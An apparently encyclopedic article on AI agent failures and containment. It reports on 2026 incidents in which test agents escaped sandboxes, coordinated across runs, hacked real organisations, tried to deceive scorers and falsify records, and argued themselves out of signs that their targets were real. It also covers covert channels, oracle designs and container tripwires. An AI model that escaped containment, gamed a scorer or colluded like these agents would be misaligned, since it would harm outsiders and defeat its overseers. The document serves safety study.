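For coding tasks, the researchers recorded each test as 1 if the agent's program passed and 0 if it failed. If an agent passes a test in eight of ten runs, its average result is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. An agent that passes in only one of the ten runs has a much higher bias² of 0.9² = 0.81.

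| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the openly available Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. A model's longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than its shorter ones, but about as accurate.

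As models got larger, variance made up a smaller share of their errors on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They therefore considered reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important, because a model can learn those consistently from its training.

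Critics objected first to the word "incoherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model counts as highly incoherent because almost all of its error comes from variance, even though it hardly ever fails. Such a model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

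The table also makes a better agent look more incoherent, because the share of error from variance on a single test always equals the pass rate (unless the agent never fails). Graham and colleagues found a similar flaw in the measure for multiple-choice questions. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000 for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. When they reanalysed three families of models with four other measures of inconsistency, the largest model was more consistent than the smallest on all four.

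This is a strong objection to the claim about model size, but it does not settle whether larger models make more consistent agents, because Graham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for this comparison. On the agent tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The finding about longer tasks holds up better. Models usually do worse on tasks that need long reasoning, and a lower pass rate would tend to reduce the share of error from variance, so the flaw in the measure does not easily explain why that share rose. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, admitted in reply to RobertM that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and revised it, but he defended the link with task length as "extremely robust". *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that it may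 come from the questions, since a long chain of reasoning can make several answers look plausible while a short chain supports only one. The experiments don't rule this out.

RobertM also complained that the study assumes that AI systems do not scheme. Sohl-Dickstein answered that scheming would show up as bias, because the system would consistently reach an outcome its developers did not want. That is true only if the system schemes during the tests. If it behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation, its scheming would not show up in these figures, so they are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about deception.

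### Planning without knowing intent

In Rabanser and colleagues' simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Suppose a company's customer-service agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and issues a badly wrong refund in one conversation out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company should expect the error to happen, but it cannot predict which customer will receive the money.

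The company can limit the loss without knowing the cause. If the payment system refuses any refund above €50 and stops at €500 a day, the company can't lose more than €500 a day in refunds. The limit holds whether the agent makes a random mistake, hands out refunds to raise its customer-satisfaction score, or has a trait that nobody noticed in training. It has to be in the payment system because an agent might not follow an instruction, as Replit's assistant showed. It also has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate limits could lose €5,000 a day.

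The likely cause still matters when the company chooses its checks. It could run the agent twice on each request and pay only if both runs agree. If each run independently goes wrong at random 10% of the time, both will go wrong only 1% of the time. But if the agent consistently misreads the refund policy, both runs will make the same mistake, and the mistake will pass the check. Repetition therefore protects against variance much better than it protects against bias. A company that can't tell whether its problem is variance or bias needs a check that doesn't rely on the same model.

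Testing should also focus on the worst case instead of the average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts without review. Emergent misalignment is another reason to repeat the tests after every fine-tuning and to include subjects the new training data did not cover.

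A spending limit works well for refunds because money is easy to count and the company can usually survive a small loss. It does not stop the same agent from emailing one customer's medical details to another. Nobody can undo that disclosure, so the company should plan as if it will eventually happen and decide whether the agent needs access to those details.

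## Unauthorised actions by agents in 2026

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real people or organisations. OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's agents used an internet connection left open by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

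All three were measuring how well models can hack. To see the models' full ability, they had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had hijacked the agents or told them to attack outsiders, so the agents were the source of the harm, as in the Australian gym booking, but on a much larger scale.

People disagree about the cause. Some blame testers who gave hacking agents a route to the internet. Others think the models were misaligned, and a few suspect a publicity stunt.

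### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents needed to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial package service. All the agents shared this server, which could fetch files from outside. Artifactory was therefore the one program separating them from the internet and from each other.

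Warning signs had been appearing for two months. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the server, asking other agents for a file it couldn't get. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of this activity at about the same time. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. An alert the next day led responders to the test, and they saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

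The agents' traffic overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it with tighter rules. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response could have delayed the restart, but according to OpenAI they did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Other staff had seen agents using it.

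Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, using another flaw that its makers did not know about. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, gained high-level access to several computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one machine to administrator-level control in less than 13 hours.

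Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own servers led its staff to the agents. A day later the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice, and a separate attack on its own infrastructure had triggered the alert, so OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face.

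According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events after the company was attacked. Safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked their analysis on leading commercial models, so they used GLM 5.2, an openly available model, instead. The paper marks these claims as preliminary.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew other agents in. The evidence about impossible tasks is strong. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

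The word "rare" is harder to accept, because OpenAI's review found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the main model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. This is reward hacking, and the model had done this before anyone gave it ExploitGym. Impossible tasks gave it a reason to look for another route, but it could have reported finding no solution.

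OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are much safer than the agents it tested. In a later experiment, the product harness and its standing instructions reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both results come from checks OpenAI ran after it knew what to look for.

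### A message board with 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

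The main message board began when an agent correctly concluded that its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how the test generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained a flag, so they spent the following days trying to deceive it.

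The agents attacked Hugging Face partly to get past such a check, but OpenAI had never switched one on. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

The two accounts differ on the motive for the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, whereas METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that already had their flags or knew that their task had no solution. Either way, the agents were after a score, and they seem to have sought Hugging Face's data only for that purpose.

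The agents also divided the work among themselves. One of them sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. It also recruited others, which found agents that were running out of time and persuaded them to risk their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR reports that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

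At least 20% of the agents whose records METR studied showed an interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% managed to make some false entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research member of the team, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In one of the most serious cases, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description. The apparent rarity of deceptive intent is somewhat reassuring, but a method that can fool an automated scorer might also mislead an investigator.

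OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and most never used the board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly among at least 20,000 agents, more than 4,000 had a task that no model had ever solved, compared with 1,200 agents on the board. Reasoning time is likely one reason that most agents didn't join, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to do so if they could reason for longer. A short test of the same model could easily have missed the behaviour.

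The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the warning signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and whether its safeguards were adequate. The company could also remove non-public information from the report. The three researchers spent six days on its premises and could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing worth about $400,000 to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts.

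That analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR also admits that, in some judgement calls, it considered whether other companies would remain willing to invite investigators. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the account of why agents sent them. Neither doubt affects the main finding that hundreds of agents worked together on an attack.

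### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and identified three incidents the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

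In each test, the agent had to find a flag on the network of a fictional company. The instructions stated that everything was simulated and that the agent had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs during them.

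In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What the agent did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
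| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | Briefly considered that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica at first, but stopped when it realised that the target was real |
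| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in the same depth |

To publish the package, the Mythos 5 agent needed an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, which required an email address. The agent concluded that it needed a phone number to get an email address, so it looked for money to buy one. It eventually found another way to register. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then gave reasons to dismiss this concern. PyPI removed the package after about an hour.

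The three incidents from the first search involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the chance that Claude attacks outsiders when it has internet access, because the review covered runs that might have had it, and Anthropic does not say how many did.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its agents had been told there was no internet access, so treating whatever they found as part of the simulation seemed reasonable. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own.

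Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The best evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could interpret results correctly when they were shown in isolation, but did not do so in the middle of its task. Researchers took the results it had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% of them as real during the incident.

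Researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real network at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, the share of replays in which its output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. It stopped trying to publish to the real registry only after being given an explicit message that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

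A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue. The full run had 1,881 actions, so an instruction at the start may have little influence by the end.

Each replay in these experiments began partway through the original run, so the model inherited a harmful plan and may have continued for that reason. AI graders also judged most of the results. Comparisons between replays are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages.

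The later work also cast doubt on Anthropic's encouraging example, in which an internal model stopped its own attack. When researchers replayed the run, the model continued attacking in most replays, so it may have stopped by chance. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear instructions might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they would be less effective with Mythos 5.

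Anthropic then built a simulated test with a misconfigured task whose only solution was outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would attack real systems. But Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems, so such statements offer little reassurance. The figures are useful for comparing the models, but they do not estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary work.

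Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's commercial models, would have caught it. OpenAI claims that a similar monitor would have caught its own agents. This is plausible because those agents wrote openly about cheating, but such a monitor may fail when a model's written reasoning mistakenly justifies its actions.

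### AISI's deliberate internet access

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations.

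Most of these actions came from a single run of Mythos 5. The agent appears to have mistaken a real open-source project for part of its task, and tried to get malicious code into it. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval of the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. Someone else ran it because they were suspicious of it, but in an isolated environment.

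According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to deceive. In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs began to cooperate although nobody had given them a way to do so.

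No agent escaped AISI's sandbox or tried to attack the institute's internal systems. The sandbox protected AISI but was not designed to protect anyone on the internet. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the test, and noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had only narrowly avoided harm and that this had depended on human vigilance.

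AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, a difficult task, open internet access and the lack of any instruction about what agents should not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions behaved the same way in other runs.

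The report gives enough detail to calculate rates by model. Two of the 19 actions came from one GPT-5.6 Sol run and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The last column gives a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate behind each result.

| Model | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
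| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

Mythos 5's rate is seven times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the ranges overlap and the true ratio could be much smaller. The two models probably do differ, because if they were equally likely to misbehave, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The other five models had about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out a rate as high as Mythos 5's. A model with that rate would have no incidents in nine runs about one time in eight.

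Even these ranges are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. Some agents found what earlier agents had left online, so one bad run could have caused another. The faulty instructions may also have affected some models more than others. The figures support the conclusion that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to act against outsiders in this test, but they can't be used to predict how it would behave in an office.

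### Which barriers failed

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, except through a package server | Left open by mistake | Granted on purpose |
| Main failure | A flawed server, and a weak response to earlier alerts | Nobody verified the isolation or watched the logs | No limits on outside contact, and no live monitoring of the test |
| Scale | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack | Seven runs, with each agent alone | 10 of 122 runs |
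| Known harm | Break-in at Hugging Face, with private code and data taken | Break-ins at several organisations, with user data taken and records deleted | None found |
| Time to detection | 11 days | Up to three months for the first three incidents, about seven for the fourth | Three days |
| First explanation | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents | Operational failure | Persistence, a hard task, faulty instructions and open access |

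Outsiders did much to limit the damage. Hugging Face shut out its intruders before OpenAI knew about them, PyPI removed the malicious package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the malicious code. The testers had concentrated on what the agents could do inside the test. AISI reacted fastest, but only because its agent used a kind of network traffic that the institute's ordinary security tools already treated as suspicious.

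All three have since tightened network access and monitoring.

### Faulty set-up, misalignment or publicity

The argument that the set-up was to blame is simplest in AISI's case. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had used no network restrictions. Given open access and disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. A human tester would probably know without a written rule not to attack strangers' systems, but an employer who relied on that would still be careless.

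Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is almost certainly true, but it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did. In AISI's test every agent had internet access, and in 112 of the 122 runs none of them misused it. Internet access made the attacks possible, but whether they happened depended on something about the model and the task.

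The test set-up explains OpenAI's incident less well than Anthropic's. Anthropic's agents could already reach the internet, whereas OpenAI's had to break through a security control, and did so again after OpenAI repaired it. OpenAI can still be faulted for relying on one shared server and for restarting the tests.

Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. By this test, OpenAI's agents were misaligned, because they wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Opus 4.7's action was closer to a mistake because, although it knew that its target was real, it wrongly assumed that it had permission. It was still reckless not to check whether it did.

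Mythos 5's behaviour is hard to interpret because nobody can be sure whether the model treated its targets as real. In July, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to false instructions about internet access. But AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and Mythos 5 again tried to spread malicious code through public software, so the false instructions can't be the full explanation. The model may still have mistaken AISI's targets for part of a fictional exercise, and AISI says its evidence on this is mixed.

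AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), supports Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning with evidence from different transcripts. Researchers asked several models whether the project's maintainer was a real person, and Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model. But a model that reasons badly about whether a person is real may not be lying, and DeepMind's distinction does not clearly cover a system that avoids finding out.

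In all three disclosures, the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, or to appear to have completed them. None was described as having a long-term aim of its own. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted. The comparison fits the AISI case well, but it fits the OpenAI case less well because those agents recognised that they were cheating and tried to hide it from the scorer.

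Both the set-up and the models seem to have been at fault, to degrees that vary by case. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on how to prevent autonomous misalignment, also highlights AISI's admission that faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened. Different parties are responsible for the two faults. Whoever runs a test can close a connection the same day, but only the developer can retrain a model, and Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training.

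Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. The companies have an interest in how people see these events, so OpenAI's descriptions of its research model as "highly capable" and its commercial safeguards as effective call for caution. But AISI sells no models, and its report is embarrassing for it. Anthropic replaced an explanation that flattered it with a less favourable one. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, and later found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records of the attack.

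## Early proposals for containing an AI

OpenAI cut its test agents off from the internet, but they still needed ordinary software, and they got out through the server that supplied it. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that it is hard to isolate a program that also has to do useful work. The first proposals for containing an AI grew out of their research. Most concern a hypothetical system at least as intelligent as a person, kept in a laboratory where a few researchers question or test it.

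### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. A company might, for example, calculate its payroll with another firm's tax software. Operating systems could already stop such a program from opening files that the customer had not shared, but stopping it from passing on the data it needed for its job was much harder. Lampson defined the confinement problem as how to run any program, even a hostile one, so that it can't send information to anyone except the customer.

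A program can leak data through three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places that one program writes to and another reads from, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels exist to carry information out, but a program can abuse them. For example, a tax firm has to see what its software charges a customer, so the software could encode part of the customer's salary in the bill. Covert channels were not meant to carry information. For example, a program can alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, which changes the computer's speed in a way that another program can observe. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling a cooling fan.

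Covert channels are hard to block because designers have to find them first. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Even a very weak channel can carry a message. If the program has some effect on the computer's speed, it can encode a message to survive the noise, though sending it may take a long time.

Lampson proposed that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Ideally it would also call no other program, but this is impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. He therefore allowed it to call programs that the customer trusts, and required every other program it calls to be confined as well. The customer also has to decide in advance what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could fix the bill before the work starts, and the operating system could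 hold the program to a set pace so that its speed reveals nothing.

Enforcing these rules can reduce a system's performance. In a 1975 reply, summarised in a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of performance, but that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How much this helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a one-gigabyte database would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than five minutes.

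### Safe questions and oracles

Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI in *Leakproofing the Singularity*. The title refers to the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how to keep a superintelligent program sealed in its environment. Lampson's rules protect secrets that a customer gives to a program. Yampolskiy kept the rules but used them to protect the people outside as well, because a superintelligence's output can be dangerous even if it contains no secrets.

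Yampolskiy proposed asking the AI only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, choosing at random takes three or six years, or four and a half on average. A correct answer from the AI saves a year and a half on average, and a wrong one delays the cure by at most three years. The answer is also a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. He suggested that a group of experts review each question before anyone asks it.

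The protocol limits the damage from a bad answer because the scientist was already willing to test both cures. It does not help when nobody has thought of a good option, which is when people would most want a superintelligence.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed a broader design called an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes oracles as strictly safer than AIs with more freedom to act, but still not particularly safe. An oracle could manipulate the people who question it, and they could come to depend on it. No barrier can solve the problem of dependence, because a government that always follows its oracle's advice has given the oracle power even if the oracle is still confined.

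### What ten bits can do

Limiting how much an oracle can say makes manipulation harder. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so *n* answers can express at most 2ⁿ different messages, however intelligent the oracle is. Ten answers, for example, allow at most 1,024 messages.

The calculation must include everything the reader can observe. If the oracle can also choose among eight noticeably different delays before each answer, the delay adds three bits per answer. Ten answers then carry 40 bits, enough for about 1.1 trillion messages. The operators can remove this covert channel by releasing all ten answers together at a time fixed in advance.

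A ten-bit answer can be very useful for choosing from a list. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 possible drugs, exactly one of which works, and needs a week to test each. Testing them in random order takes 512.5 weeks on average, or almost ten years. An honest oracle could identify the right one in ten bits, and the laboratory would need only a week to check it.

Ten bits are almost useless for explaining anything. In a common encoding, one letter takes eight bits, so a page of 2,000 characters needs 16,000 yes-or-no answers. At one answer a minute, day and night, that would take about 11 days. Compression would reduce the number, but not to anywhere near ten. Operators who widen the channel enough to receive a page of explanation also risk being persuaded by the AI.

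Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show that short answers that are safe separately can be dangerous when combined. Suppose the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle can send only 32 different messages, but together they can send 1,024, which may not all be safe. The two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. To prevent this, the operators have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, which is possible only if half an answer can be checked. A single oracle could also assemble a dangerous message over several questions if it were maximising later rewards as well, so its reward must depend only on the current question.

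The same paper describes a "counterfactual oracle", which can give long answers but gains nothing by influencing its readers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time it shuts the oracle down without a reward before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

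where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's prediction, and *S* is a score that is highest on average for an honest prediction. Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it has no reason to write something manipulative.

The counterfactual design also makes the oracle less useful, because the oracle predicts a world in which nobody has seen its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When people could read the predictions, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual prediction is 6. If investors read that prediction, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 instead. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but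 not for published ones.

The counterfactual oracle also depends on a scorer that it can't manipulate. This assumption looks hard to satisfy, given that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive an imagined scorer.

### Containers for testing

*The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, focuses more on how researchers could test an AI during development than on questioning a finished superintelligence. It examines how to build a container that keeps such tests safe and reliable when the AI's goals and abilities are unknown. One of its examples is a program for playing Super Mario Brothers that develops into a general intelligence, though its developers would have little reason to expect danger.

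MIRI, an AI safety institute in Berkeley, published slides by Babcock that use the same example. The slides list what advanced AIs with many different goals would probably want: more AIs like themselves, control over the environment they run in, access to outside resources, and good test scores. Finding security flaws in the container could help an AI get all of these. In 2026 OpenAI's agents sought the last three.

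According to the slides, a container should run only the code researchers want, where they want it, with no unexpected inputs or outputs and with accurate logs. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) adds that the AI must not be able to change its test results, the systems that monitor it or the hardware. Disconnecting the AI from the network is not enough, because it could still falsify its results or hide a copy of itself in a device's built-in software.

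They name three dangers: information leakage, as in Lampson's problem; social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security; and a cyberattack from within the container. In 2017 they saw encouraging progress on social engineering, thanks to proposals for narrow channels, but wrote that "essentially no work" had addressed an AI that tampers with data or hacks its way to the internet, which turned out to be the urgent problem in 2026.

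The 2016 paper lists four mechanisms for confining an AI: physical separation, programming languages that rule out unsafe operations, sandboxing by the operating system, and virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer. The 2017 paper adds emulation, in which software imitates a processor one instruction at a time. This is much slower, but analysts already used it to study malware. The researchers advised developers to adapt existing tools instead of writing new ones, and to combine tools from different categories as defence in depth. Critical flaws had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandbox and virtual machine product they examined.

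AI software is harder to isolate than an ordinary program. Large models need many computers working together, and the tools the researchers reviewed were not designed for this. Models also run on graphics processors, whose control software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine.

The researchers sorted containment into three levels by how much inconvenience developers would tolerate.

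| Level | Cost to developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Little effort to set up or use | Firewalls, software sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Slower or dearer, but within the same order of magnitude | Live outside supervision tested with drills, no memory of the researchers between runs, special hardware |
| Heavy | So high that a developer in a race would fall behind | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, computing on data that stays encrypted, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

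Earlier researchers assumed the AI would be superintelligent, so they concentrated on heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues thought that few developers would accept such tight restrictions, and that a container is worthless if researchers disable part of it to get their work done. This correction was valuable because a moderately strong barrier that stays on will usually protect people better than a very strong one that somebody switches off.

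Babcock and colleagues also recommended adding tripwires in case a barrier fails. These shut the AI down when they detect something suspicious. They warned that developers may ignore a tripwire that gives false alarms. A technical tripwire might detect that the AI has changed its own code, while a semantic one would look for dangerous content in its plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what kind of algorithms advanced AI would use. Many current models write out their reasoning in English, which makes this kind of monitoring possible, though not always reliable, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

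Another guideline is to hide information from the AI, including details of its container, security manuals, books on psychology and facts about the researchers. This conflicts with a different safety project, in which an AI learns what people value, because the information about people it needs for this would also help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues left this conflict unresolved.

### A common vocabulary

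Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, complained that containment researchers used too many different definitions. They built an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how its terms relate, with five levels and 32 coded terms taken from the academic literature. The top level has three kinds of object: humans, artificial general intelligences and the "cyberworld" in which they meet. Objects have attributes, such as hardware, location and autonomy, and relationships, such as attack and defence. Containment is a relationship that prevents one agent from disrupting the cyberworld without authorisation, or that keeps the situation stable once a conflict has begun.

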